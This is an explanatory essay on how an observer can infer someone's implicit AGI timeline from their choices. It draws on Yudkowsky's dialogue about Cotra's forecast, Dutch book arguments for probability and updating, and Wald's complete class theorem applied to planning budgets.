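# Inferring a forecaster's implicit timeline from behaviour and planning

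## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a timeline is a person's estimate of when some milestone will arrive. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Many people who work on AI state their timelines in public. Others decline to, but they still choose careers, decide whether to save for retirement, take or refuse bets, and prepare more for some dates than for others. An implicit timeline, or implicit distribution, is a set of probabilities over dates that an observer attributes to someone because it would make sense of what they do, whether or not they have stated it.

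Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), briefly argued that he must have such a distribution himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), a long essay written as a dialogue. Its main target is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her median estimate for when the computing power needed to train a human-level AI would become affordable was about 2050. Yudkowsky objected that people can almost never predict when an invention of this kind will arrive until it is perhaps two years away, and often not even then. An imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy responds by asking whether Yudkowsky's own implicit distribution doesn't have a median too.

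He answers that he has never tried to force a median year out of his brain, but he accepts that he still has "some implicit probability distribution" and that, to the extent that he doesn't act as if he had one, he must be acting "incoherently in self-defeating ways". He adds that anyone who knows the laws of coherence will admit that their planning shows signs of "weighing some paths through time more than others". When a second imaginary critic presses him, he concedes that his outward behaviour seems to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". He has therefore put better than even odds on AGI before 2050, based on how his own behaviour looks from outside, while refusing to name a year.

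The argument combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that anyone whose decisions are coherent behaves as though they had assigned probabilities to the possible dates. This claim is about an idealised chooser, so it is a matter for theorems, and it could be true even if no living person were that coherent. The second is that Yudkowsky himself has a distribution, although he has never written it down. People are only roughly coherent, so this is partly a question of psychology, and his wording allows that he may not have one, in which case some of his behaviour would be self-defeating. The third is that an observer can infer the distribution from behaviour, as Yudkowsky does when he infers a median from his own. An observer might be unable to do this even for a perfectly coherent person, because many different combinations of belief and desire lead to the same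 act. The sections below test these claims in turn.

None of the three requires anyone to do arithmetic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes this point in *The Bayesian Mindset*, on his blog Cold Takes. In his summary of the theorems, either you act as if you were maximising the expected value of whatever you care about, or something is wrong with your decisions. The fault may be serious, such as accepting bets that together lose money whatever happens (a "Dutch book"), or merely odd, such as picking A over B but switching to B when someone adds C to the menu. Nobody has to write the probabilities down, so Yudkowsky can keep his year to himself without breaking any rule of coherence.

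### Credences, utilities and dates

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by a person's own lights. To find the expected utility of an action, take each way the world might turn out, multiply the credence in it by the utility of what the action would lead to there, and add up the products:

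EU(action) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Someone who maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest total.

A timeline distribution spreads credence over dates. It is easiest to write as a cumulative probability, the chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of a given year. The median is the year in which that chance reaches 50%. The hazard rate is the chance of arrival in the next year, given that AGI has not arrived yet. It equals the probability of arrival in that year divided by the probability that the year begins without AGI. Some credence also belongs to "never". If that share is more than half, the distribution has no median.

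Two invented forecasters at the end of 2026 both have a median of 2036, but one has a wide distribution and the other a narrow one. Each hazard rate is the yearly average over the period since the date in the row above.

| By the end of | Wide: AGI has arrived | Wide: hazard rate | Narrow: AGI has arrived | Narrow: hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 10.6% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 2031 | 35% | 6.7% | 10% | 2.8% |
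| 2036 | 50% | 5.1% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 2046 | 60% | 2.2% | 90% | 14.9% |
| 2066 | 70% | 1.4% | 97% | 5.8% |
| Never | 20% | – | 1% | – |

The remaining 10% and 2% fall after 2066. The wide forecaster thinks AGI is most likely to appear in the next two years and would relax a little with each year that passes without it. The narrow forecaster expects almost nothing before 2029, but by the late 2030s gives AGI about a one-in-seven chance of appearing each year.

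Suppose each of them could start a five-year doctorate in January 2027. They value the degree at 10 if they finish before AGI arrives and at 0 if they don't, and they value a job they could take instead at 7 in either case. For the wide forecaster, the doctorate has an expected utility of 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, so the job is the better choice. For the narrow forecaster, it has an expected utility of 0.90 × 10 = 9, so the doctorate is better, even though both forecasters have the same median.

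The wide forecaster has more reason than the narrow one to save for retirement. Suppose a pension matters mainly if there is still no AGI in 2066. The wide forecaster gives that a 30% chance, and the narrow one only 3%. The wide forecaster may well turn down the doctorate because AGI could come too soon, and keep paying into a pension because AGI may not come at all. A single distribution accounts for both choices, though a neighbour might take them for hypocrisy.

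In the same example, an observer who knew these utilities and saw a student enrol could conclude that the student gives AGI less than a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. The observer could not work out the student's median from the enrolment. If the student loved research and valued the finished degree at 12, the wide forecaster's probabilities would also justify enrolling (0.65 × 12 = 7.8), so the observer's 30% limit would be wrong.

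### Stated timelines and what they are about

Even a stated timeline can mislead if the listener has a different milestone in mind. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which would cover the whole human range, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after that. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the 50% estimate for 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Adding three to six years puts his even-odds date for full AGI at roughly 2031 to 2034.

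In April and May, a panel of AI experts gave dates that look decades apart from his. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records at this kind of prediction, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

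Newspapers would print 2050 as the experts' median, but the figure leaves out the 20% who, so to speak, never get there. Multiply through by 0.8 and the chance is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the later 2050s. (The sum is rough, since a panel's median answers to two separate questions need not multiply neatly.)

Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between Legg and the panel. Someone could consistently believe that minimal AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2028 and that the panel's much harder standard is decades off, but Legg doesn't, given his estimate of three to six years. Definitions also can't explain why the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has shorter timelines than the panel. Its milestone is an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's. In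 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They had evidence that the panel lacked in the spring, above all a report from the evaluator METR on how fast progress at the AI company Anthropic had become, but the two groups still plainly expect different futures.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other things people mean by a timeline: the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. Conduct is vaguer than any of these because it doesn't specify which event the person has in mind. A researcher who drops a ten-year project may be thinking of a point of no return that falls well before or well after anything an expert panel would call AGI.

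### Whether to state a distribution at all

Yudkowsky kept his timeline to himself because he thought naming particular years was "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that his spoken probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions" if he tried to put weight on them. He also thought timelines were bad for people's mental health, including his own. The worry about numbers was an old one, that someone who translates a gut feeling into "one in a thousand" has no guarantee that such things will happen one time in a thousand. He allowed that a Bayesian, someone who reasons in degrees of belief, may try to put even this uncertainty into a distribution, but said a wise one wouldn't expect the result to be much good. He advised finding a general policy that would work with two years' warning or less.

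Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, agreed in the comments on the essay that such a policy was worth having, but thought this changed the subject. He argued that a distribution matters for advising people on whether to go to graduate school and for choosing what sort of research to do. He thought Cotra's framework was the best available way to get one, though he replaced her six biological estimates of the computing power required with his own spread and got earlier dates than hers.

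Kokotajlo seems right on the narrow point. A student can't decide whether to start a five-year degree just by being ready for a two-year warning, and the chance that AGI arrives before graduation affects that decision even if nobody states it. Yudkowsky could accept this and still tell the student to go with an unspoken hunch. The remaining dispute is whether putting the hunch into numbers makes it worse.

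Karnofsky's defence of the report rests more on how a written estimate helps other people. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he describes it as a tool for informing timelines, more useful for "bounding" the date than for pinpointing it. If a brute-force way of training such an AI would work and would become affordable by some year, then somebody will plausibly have built one by that year, either that way or by a cheaper route, so the calculation gives a soft upper limit. He thought it most useful to readers who started out feeling that such an AI was nowhere close, and he didn't think it should sway anyone who had short timelines for other reasons. The analysis was also compatible with a range of forecasts. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, people he knew had read the same analysis and settled on fifteen years or less, and he took the dialogue to imply that Yudkowsky's median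 was between 2025 and 2040.

Five years later, Cotra's written forecast has held up badly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, and notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" looks better, but it is so loose that many outcomes would have vindicated it, and the new paradigm he thought might overtake deep learning has not yet appeared. But Cotra had written down her assumptions, so other people could find and correct the faulty one, which they could not have done with an intuition. She had put the yearly gain from better algorithms at about 30%, and it turned out to be about 200%. When John Crox put measured values into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

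Yudkowsky's side has since moved closer to stating a distribution. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the online companion to his book with Nate Soares, still says that nobody knows. But MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* says that MIRI's staff would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. This amounts to a verbal distribution with most of its probability within twenty years.

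For some decisions, words like these may be enough. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed the chance that an explosion in AI capabilities would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They agreed that the gap was not large and that civilisation needs a plan on either figure. But the same gap could decide whether a student chooses the doctorate or the job.

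## How betting prices reveal probabilities

The idea that a person's bets reveal their degrees of belief took its modern form between 1926 and 1937. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, read his essay *Truth and Probability* to the Moral Science Club there in 1926, and it was published in 1931, after his death. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who knew nothing of Ramsey's work, gave a series of lectures in Paris in 1935, which were published in 1937 and are known in English as *Foresight*. In *The notion of subjective probability*, Galavotti finds only one anticipation of the definition they shared, in Émile Borel's 1924 review of a book by John Maynard Keynes.

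On this definition, a forecaster's credence in an event is the price she puts on a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose the ticket pays if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. If 40 cents is both the most she would pay for it and the least she would accept for selling it, her credence in AGI by 2030 is 0.40. Her price scales with the payout, so she would value a ticket that pays $100 at $40. At 40 cents, the $1 ticket is a fair bet by her own estimate. If she buys it, she gains 60 cents with probability 0.40 and loses 40 cents with probability 0.60, so her expected gain is zero.

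For a betting price to reveal a forecaster's probability, she has to be willing to take either side of the bet. If she knew she would be buying, she could name a price below her real one, and if she knew she would be selling, she could name one above it. If somebody else picks her side after she names the price, her safest choice is the price at which she doesn't mind which side she gets, much as a child will cut a cake evenly if another child chooses the slice.

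De Finetti and Ramsey differed over how literally to take the betting. De Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), identified the credence with the price. Ramsey had noticed that people are reluctant to bother with small bets, and he wanted to measure stakes by what a person ultimately values, with money as a rough stand-in. In a short 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he also dropped the psychological reading of his theory and instead treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky's account of himself is similar, since he reports no number in his head, only conduct that would be incoherent unless some set of numbers fitted it.

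### Three tickets that cost too much

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster prices three tickets on when AGI will arrive, and that everyone trusts some judge to rule on whether it has. The winning ticket pays $1. She values "by the end of 2030" at $0.40, "2031–2040" at $0.35 and "later or never" at $0.40. A bookmaker who sells her all three at those prices collects $1.15 and later pays out $1, because exactly one ticket will win.

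| AGI arrives | She pays for the tickets | She collects | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 1.15 | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| 2031–2040 | 1.15 | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| Later or never | 1.15 | 1.00 | −0.15 |

She could have arrived at these prices by an honest mistake. When a friend asks whether AGI will arrive by 2040, she says 60%, which leaves 40% for later or never. When the friend asks about the two periods before 2040 separately, she thinks of good reasons for each and says 40% and 35%. She has now valued AGI by 2040 at 0.60 as a single ticket and at 0.75 as two tickets, one for each period.

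She has broken the rule of additivity. If two outcomes can't both happen, the price of a ticket on "one or the other" must equal the sum of their separate prices. Let the separate prices be q₁ and q₂ and the price of the combined ticket be r. If r is less than q₁ + q₂, the bookmaker sells her the two separate tickets and buys the combined one from her, which leaves her down by q₁ + q₂ − r. She can't recover this loss, because if one of the outcomes occurs, she collects $1 on the ticket she holds and owes $1 on the ticket she sold, and if neither occurs, no more money changes hands. If r is greater than q₁ + q₂, the bookmaker reverses every trade and she loses r − q₁ − q₂. With her prices for AGI by 2040, the loss is 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.60 = 0.15.

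The remaining two rules are simpler. No price may fall below zero, because someone with a negative price would pay another person to take a ticket and then owe them a dollar if it won. A ticket on something certain must be priced at exactly $1, because anyone who values it at 90 cents will sell it for 90 cents and then owe a dollar. The Dutch book theorem combines these results. If a person's prices break any of the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices will lose them money whatever happens.

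The fact that breaking the rules of probability exposes people to a sure loss is not enough reason to obey them, because people whose prices obey the rules might be exposed too. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, calls this a gaping loophole. He compares it to the fact that people who break any given rule will eventually die, as will people who keep it. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955, closes the loophole by showing that if prices obey the rules of probability, no book of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

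*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that the proof needs only expected values. Suppose the forecaster cuts her price for "later or never" to 0.25, so that the three prices add up to 1. The bookmaker leaves her holding *a* tickets on "by 2030", *b* on "2031–2040" and *c* on "later or never", where a negative number means that she has sold tickets. Her net cost is K = 0.40*a* + 0.35*b* + 0.25*c*, so she ends up with *a* − K, *b* − K or *c* − K, depending on when AGI arrives. The average of these three results, weighted by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, is K − K = 0. Three losses can't average zero, so whatever mixture the bookmaker picks, she breaks even or comes out ahead in at least one future.

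The converse theorem covers only a finite number of bets, which leaves room for one odd view about timelines. Imagine someone who is sure that AGI will arrive one day but thinks every future year is equally likely. If she set the same positive price for each year's ticket, however small, the prices would eventually add up to more than $1, so she must price every ticket at zero. She would then give away a ticket for each year, and one of them is bound to win. But a bookmaker would need infinitely many tickets to guarantee a profit. Hájek also cites cases in which a person can reasonably accept each of infinitely many deals but refuse the whole collection. De Finetti declined to rule out beliefs like hers, although they have the strange consequence that she is certain AGI will arrive but gives it zero probability of arriving by any particular date.

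### When 2030 passes without AGI

Beliefs about dates need updating as time passes, so rules for prices at a single moment are not enough. The forecaster's repaired prices were 0.40 for "by 2030", 0.35 for "2031–2040" and 0.25 for "later or never". If 2030 ends without AGI, the "by 2030" ticket is worthless, and she should divide the other two prices by their sum, 0.60, so that they add up to 1. The price of "2031–2040" should become 0.35/0.60, or about 0.583, and that of "later or never" 0.25/0.60, or about 0.417. Bayesians call this conditionalising. The new credence in a proposition is the old credence that both it and the evidence are true, divided by the old credence in the evidence.

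Bets placed today are enough to justify part of this. De Finetti used a conditional bet, which here is a ticket on "2031–2040" that costs *c* and is fully refunded if AGI arrives by 2030. The forecaster can get the same results from ordinary tickets by buying "2031–2040" for 0.35 and a ticket that pays *c* if AGI arrives by 2030 for 0.40*c*. The two arrangements should have the same price, so *c* = 0.35 + 0.40*c*, which gives *c* ≈ 0.583.

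That settles only what she should pay now for a bet that may lapse, not what price she should quote in January 2031. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking noticed in 1967 that if her new prices obey the rules of probability among themselves, no set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss. To guarantee that she loses, a bookmaker has to trade with her at both times. David Lewis worked out how to do this, in an argument that Paul Teller first reported in print in 1973.

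Suppose she plans to go on quoting 0.40 for "2031–2040" if 2030 passes quietly, and the bookmaker knows it. At the end of 2026 he sells her three things, each at a price she considers fair:

- the ticket on "2031–2040", for 0.35;
- a refund ticket that pays 0.583 if AGI arrives by 2030, for 0.583 × 0.40 = 0.233;
- a side bet that pays 0.183 if AGI does not arrive by 2030, for 0.183 × 0.60 = 0.110.

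The 0.183 is the difference between the price she should quote in 2031 and the price she plans to quote. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the bookmaker buys a ticket on "2031–2040" from her in January 2031 at her new price of 0.40. Otherwise, he does nothing more.

| | AGI by 2030 | AGI in 2031–2040 | AGI later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end of 2026 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Her "2031–2040" ticket | 0 | +1.000 | 0 |
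| Refund ticket | +0.583 | 0 | 0 |
| Side bet | 0 | +0.183 | +0.183 |
| Sale in January 2031 | – | +0.400 | +0.400 |
| Owed on the ticket she sold | – | −1.000 | 0 |
| Net result | −0.110 | −0.110 | −0.110 |

In effect, she is buying a bet at 0.583 that she already plans to sell at 0.40. Without the side bet, she would lose 0.183 if 2030 passed without AGI and break even otherwise. The side bet spreads that loss across every outcome, so she is certain to lose (0.583 − 0.40) × 0.60 = 0.11. If she had planned to quote more than 0.583, the bookmaker would have traded the other way.

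Lewis's strategy works only against someone with a plan. Bas van Fraassen objected that a bookmaker can't work out which bets to offer a person who hasn't decided in advance how to respond, although Hájek adds that the bookmaker could still choose the right ones by luck. David Christensen raised a more fundamental objection, asking why one person's prices in 2026 and 2031 should agree any more than a husband's and wife's do. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who give different odds on a capability explosion before 2029, are jointly open to a Dutch book. A bookmaker could buy a ticket from Erdil for 20 cents, sell one to Kokotajlo for 50 and keep the difference, but nobody would call either man irrational for that.

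The comparison seems fair for a forecaster who changes her mind in 2031. It is less convincing for one who plans that change in 2026, because she already knows both prices and intends to lose money at them.

The price must move to 0.583 only if the forecaster has learned nothing except that AGI has not arrived, and by 2031 a real forecaster will have learned far more. Suppose she thinks now that, if 2030 passes without AGI, progress is equally likely to have stalled or to have carried on. She would quote 0.40 after a stall and 0.767 otherwise. The average is 0.583, so she is coherent, yet after a stall she will quote the same 0.40 as the forecaster who lost money in Lewis's example. An onlooker who saw only the two quotations could not tell the two forecasters apart. But she can't coherently expect today that her price will average 0.40 if 2030 passes without AGI.

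The philosopher Gallow has shown that conditionalising can itself expose a forecaster to a sure loss when the possible pieces of news overlap. Suppose she will hear about exactly one of two delays, at laboratory A or at laboratory B, though both may have happened. If she conditionalises on the delay itself, her credence that both laboratories are behind schedule will rise whichever one she hears about. A bookmaker can then make a sure profit by buying a ticket on "both" from her beforehand and selling it back afterwards at a higher price. She can protect herself by treating the news as "I heard about A" or "I heard about B", since exactly one of these will be true. Lewis apparently thought that an ideally rational person's evidence always divides up this way, but few people who follow AI news have evidence that does.

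### Always thirty years away

It is an old joke that some technologies are always thirty years away, and the usual implication is that whoever says so isn't updating. But a coherent forecaster can say it for ever. Suppose that her hazard rate, *h*, is the same every year. For the median to be thirty years off, the chance of thirty quiet years in a row must be one half:

(1 − *h*)³⁰ = 0.5, so *h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/30) ≈ 0.023

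A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate of about 2.3% a year has a median of 2056 at the end of 2026. If ten years pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, her hazard rate stays the same and her median moves to 2066. Her credence in AGI by 2056 falls from 50% to 37%, as conditionalising requires. She initially gave a 29.4% probability to AGI arriving between 2037 and 2056, and 79.4% to it not arriving by the end of 2036, and 0.294/0.794 is 0.37. Because she updates this way, a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit by betting with her, even if he knows in advance how she will revise her forecasts.

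She does have to assume that years without AGI are no evidence about the hazard rate. Someone who is unsure of the rate will take each such year as a sign that it is low, and their median can move back by more than a year for each year that passes. The wide forecaster in the earlier example had a median of 2036 at the end of 2026. If 2031 ends without AGI, 65% of the original credence is left, and half of that falls before about 2060, which becomes the new median. In five years, the forecast has gone from ten years away to nearly thirty, with no news except the absence of AGI. Over the same period, the narrow forecaster's median moves from 2036 to about 2037.

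The jump made by the forecaster with the wide distribution follows from the probabilities they held all along, though to an observer it looks like they are abandoning a failed prediction. A predicted date that keeps moving later is evidence of incoherence only if the observer knows the shape of the earlier distribution and what the forecaster has learned since.

### What the bets take for granted

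*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates two assumptions about prices. The first links the price of a single bet to the bettor's credence. The second, called the package principle, is that the price of several bets together equals the sum of their separate prices. Both assumptions are open to doubt, more so for bets on AGI than for bets on a coin toss.

To begin with, a person may have no single price at which she would both buy and sell, and someone with a gap between the two can avoid every sure loss without having precise probabilities at all. Even a person with precise credences may not trade at them, because buyers pay now and collect later. Darrell Rowbottom raised this point, and over the decades that timelines cover the effect is large. At 4% interest, a certain dollar at the end of 2040 is worth about 58 cents at the end of 2026. A forecaster with a credence of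 0.25 in "later or never" should therefore pay only about 14 cents for the ticket. At 25 cents she would be glad to sell and unwilling to buy. Her cash prices for all three tickets will add up to less than a dollar, and a bookmaker who buys the set from her has merely lent her money. (Whether a dollar will be worth as much after AGI as before it is a separate difficulty.)

She may also prefer not to bet, perhaps because she dislikes gambling or works at an AI company where a wager against AGI would look odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that someone can prevent any loss by turning the bookmaker away, and that it would be false to assume people always accept bets they consider fair.

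Some propositions can't support an ordinary bet. Nobody could ever collect on "AGI never arrives", so the example used a ticket that pays if there is no AGI by the end of 2040. A ticket that pays after everyone is dead is useless to its holder, so actual wagers on the end of the world have to pay the person betting on it in advance.

When an event could stay secret, the price you would pay for a conditional bet can differ from your conditional credence. Suppose you think that if a laboratory built AGI in secret, the public would probably never find out. Now consider a bet that the public will find out, with a refund unless someone confirms that a laboratory has done it. You should pay nearly full price, because the bet only stands if there is confirmation, and by then the public will almost certainly know. Your price is therefore high even though your conditional credence is low. Hájek makes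 the same point using the example of a person who wonders whether the CIA is spying on them.

The proof of additivity relies on the package principle, because the bookmaker needs the forecaster to accept several bets together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two bets but sensibly refuse to make both. Similarly, the forecaster with prices of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.40 may see that buying all three tickets would guarantee a loss. After buying the first two, she might offer no more than 0.25 for "later or never". The usual repair is to make the bets in units of utility, so that needs like the bus fare no longer distort the calculation. But philosophers usually define utility using a theorem about preferences that already yields probabilities. If that theorem is sound, Hájek remarks, the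 Dutch book argument may be unnecessary.

Brian Hedden has found a circularity even in the price of a single bet. The standard calculation multiplies the possible loss by one minus the credence in winning. This assumes that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what the argument should prove. Suppose the forecaster really does have credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.40 in the outcomes on the three tickets, but values a bet by weighting the gain or loss in each outcome by her credence in that outcome. At a price of *x*, the "by 2030" ticket gains her 1 − *x* with a weight of 0.40 and loses her *x* with a combined weight of 0.75, so it breaks even at 0.40/1.15, or 0.348. The other two break even at 0.304 and 0.348. Because these prices add up to 1, a bookmaker who sells her all three tickets makes no profit, and her betting doesn't reveal that her credences break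 the rules of probability.

### A loss as a symptom

Most defenders of the argument now say that the lost money was never the point. Ramsey's own words support them. In the passage Hájek quotes, Ramsey objects that the choice of someone who breaks the rules would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". He mentions the cunning bettor only afterwards, as an illustration. The forecaster who values AGI by 2040 at 0.60 as one ticket and 0.75 as two has this fault even if she never meets a bookmaker. Brad Armendt calls it divided-mind inconsistency, giving the same thing two valuations at the same time.

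This answers the objections that she could refuse to bet, that real bookmakers are rare, and that the same prices could make her money. If a bookmaker *bought* all three of her tickets for $1.15, she would be certain to gain 15 cents, and Hájek has built a mock argument for breaking the rules of probability on such "Czech books". He answers it by letting people accept bets that look better than fair as well as fair ones. A coherent forecaster will then also make a sure gain, for instance by buying the three tickets for 20 cents each, so incoherence loses its supposed advantage.

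Other objections remain. Someone who rejects the package principle will deny that two tickets are the same thing as one combined ticket. Someone who is only 90% confident of a mathematical theorem, because she hasn't heard of the proof, breaks the rule that certainties cost a dollar, but she hasn't given the same thing two different values. And Christensen (1996) doubted that the fault lies in anyone's preferences. A person who is more confident that AGI will arrive by 2030 than that it will arrive by 2040 has made a mistake about AGI, even if they don't care about bets. He therefore proposed that credences merely sanction certain bets as fair, whatever the person goes on to do. His critics reply that beliefs alone don't sanction any bet, since a bet is fair or unfair only to somebody who wants something.

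Pettigrew (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, starts from the role of credences in guiding decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts only a loss that occurs in every future that is possible as far as the person can tell, and concludes that anyone open to such a loss has irrational beliefs. This standard does not count the woman who hasn't heard of the proof as irrational. The encyclopedia entry questions whether a practical flaw is the right basis for judging beliefs. It concludes more modestly that, given substantial assumptions about how people value options, the laws of probability are something like consistency conditions on partial belief. It considers the argument for conditionalising weaker, and says it supports only the advice not to commit in advance to some other rule.

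The modest conclusion is probably enough for Yudkowsky's claim. The encyclopedia also uses his word, "self-defeating", for the valuations of a person open to a Dutch book. But the fault arises only in someone who values the relevant options inconsistently. A person who has never compared AGI by 2030 with AGI by 2040, and who would have no price to offer if asked, has not yet done anything self-defeating, because a bookmaker needs prices to construct a Dutch book.

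James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gave an argument for the laws of probability in 1998 that doesn't rely on behaviour. He argued that credences which break these laws are needlessly inaccurate. One way to measure inaccuracy, which de Finetti came to favour over bets, is to add up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose a forecaster has credences of 0.40 that AGI arrives by 2030, 0.35 that it arrives in 2031–2040, and 0.40 that it comes later or never. If it arrives by 2030, the penalty is 0.6² + 0.35² + 0.4² = 0.6425. Taking 0.05 off each credence gives 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, and reduces the penalty to 0.635. The lower credences also do better by 0.0075 in the other two cases, so they are more accurate whatever happens. Joyce's argument depends on accepting a suitable measure of inaccuracy,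 and because it makes no use of choices, it doesn't help an observer who has only a person's choices to go on.

### Which dates are left

A forecaster's prices can be coherent whatever timeline she holds. Prices of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 are coherent, and so are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. A bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit against Karnofsky's median of about 2060, or against one of 2030. A forecaster could even put all her credence on a single day in 2033. She would very likely lose her money, but nobody could be certain of taking it from her.

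An observer can use coherence to infer prices a forecaster hasn't stated. If she would trade at 0.40 on AGI by 2030 and at 0.35 on AGI in 2031–2040, and her prices are coherent, she must value "after 2040 or never" at 0.25, even if she has never thought about it. But the observer needs the first two prices to infer the third, and most people have never quoted any.

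## How choices among plans yield probabilities and utilities

Most people who prepare for AGI divide money, staff and years of work among projects, and never quote a price for a betting ticket. Some projects are useful mainly if AGI comes soon, and others mainly if it comes late. Like a set of prices, a plan can contain a needless loss. To avoid one, the planner has to trade the possible futures off against each other at a consistent rate.

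Suppose a foundation runs a training programme and a policy office, and scores how much each contributes to preparation for AGI arriving before 2035 ("early") and after it ("late"). The training programme could give up 1 unit of early preparation and gain 3 units of late preparation by replacing short courses with doctorates. The policy office could exchange late preparation for early, one unit for one, by replacing long-term research with emergency planning. The foundation turns down both changes. It would have done better to give up 1 early unit in the training programme and 2 late units in the policy office, because it would have gained 1 unit of each kind overall.

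| | Early AGI | Late AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Training programme | −1 | +3 |
| Policy office | +2 | −2 |
| Net change | +1 | +1 |

The original plan was dominated, because the same budget could have bought more preparation for both futures. Rejecting the change in the training programme makes sense only if the foundation values 1 early unit at 3 or more late units, and rejecting the change in the policy office only if it values 1 early unit at 1 late unit or less. No exchange rate meets both conditions. Two managers with different hunches about AGI could easily produce such a plan, each making defensible choices for their own half.

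As the foundation makes these changes, the returns will diminish. Suppose it stops when a further change to either project would trade 1 early unit for 2 late ones. It then acts as if an early unit were worth twice as much as a late one, which gives the two futures weights of 2/3 and 1/3. An observer who knows these weights can predict that the foundation will reject a third project that offers 1.5 late units for each early one and accept one that offers 2.5. A future can have a high weight because it is likely or because preparation does a lot of good in it, so these planning weights are not yet probabilities.

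### Weights for any number of futures

The same reasoning works for any number of futures. Write a plan as a list of scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, one for each future. Suppose the available plans form a convex set, which means that whenever the planner could have either of two plans, she could also have any mixture of them, such as half of each. Then for every undominated plan there are weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, none of them negative and at least one positive, that give the plan the highest available total:

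w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With two futures, the proof can be drawn on a graph. Each plan is a point, with its early score on the horizontal axis and its late score on the vertical axis. The available plans fill a convex shape, meaning one without dents. An undominated plan lies on the upper right edge of the shape, so a straight line through it can separate the available plans from all the points that would be better in both futures. The slope of the line gives the exchange rate between early and late units. At a sharp corner, many lines separate the two sets, so a range of weights fits the same plan.

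Conversely, if every weight is positive, a plan with the highest total can't be dominated, because any plan that dominated it would have a higher total. Coherence therefore allows any positive weights on early and late AGI, as it allowed any timeline in the case of bets.

The mathematician Abraham Wald proved a result of this kind for statistics in the 1940s, known as the complete class theorem. A planner doesn't know the true state of the world and must choose a rule for what to do after each piece of evidence she might see. Every rule has an expected loss in each state. Wald showed that any undominated rule has the lowest average loss under some weighting of the states. A planner who follows such a rule therefore acts as if she took those weights as her initial probabilities and conditionalised on the evidence.

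In its simplest form, the theorem assumes a finite list of states, a known numerical loss for each action in each state, and known probabilities for the evidence given each state. The planner judges a rule by its average loss in each state, and she may choose between rules at random, which makes the set of achievable losses convex. This set must also include its boundary, which rules out an endless series of slightly better rules with no best one. If there are infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some undominated rules may not fit any set of weights themselves but only be limits of rules that do.

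These are large assumptions to make about AGI. A forecaster would have to know how probable this year's benchmark results were if AGI is three years away and if it is thirty years away. Wald's theorem supplies only her prior weights on those timelines.

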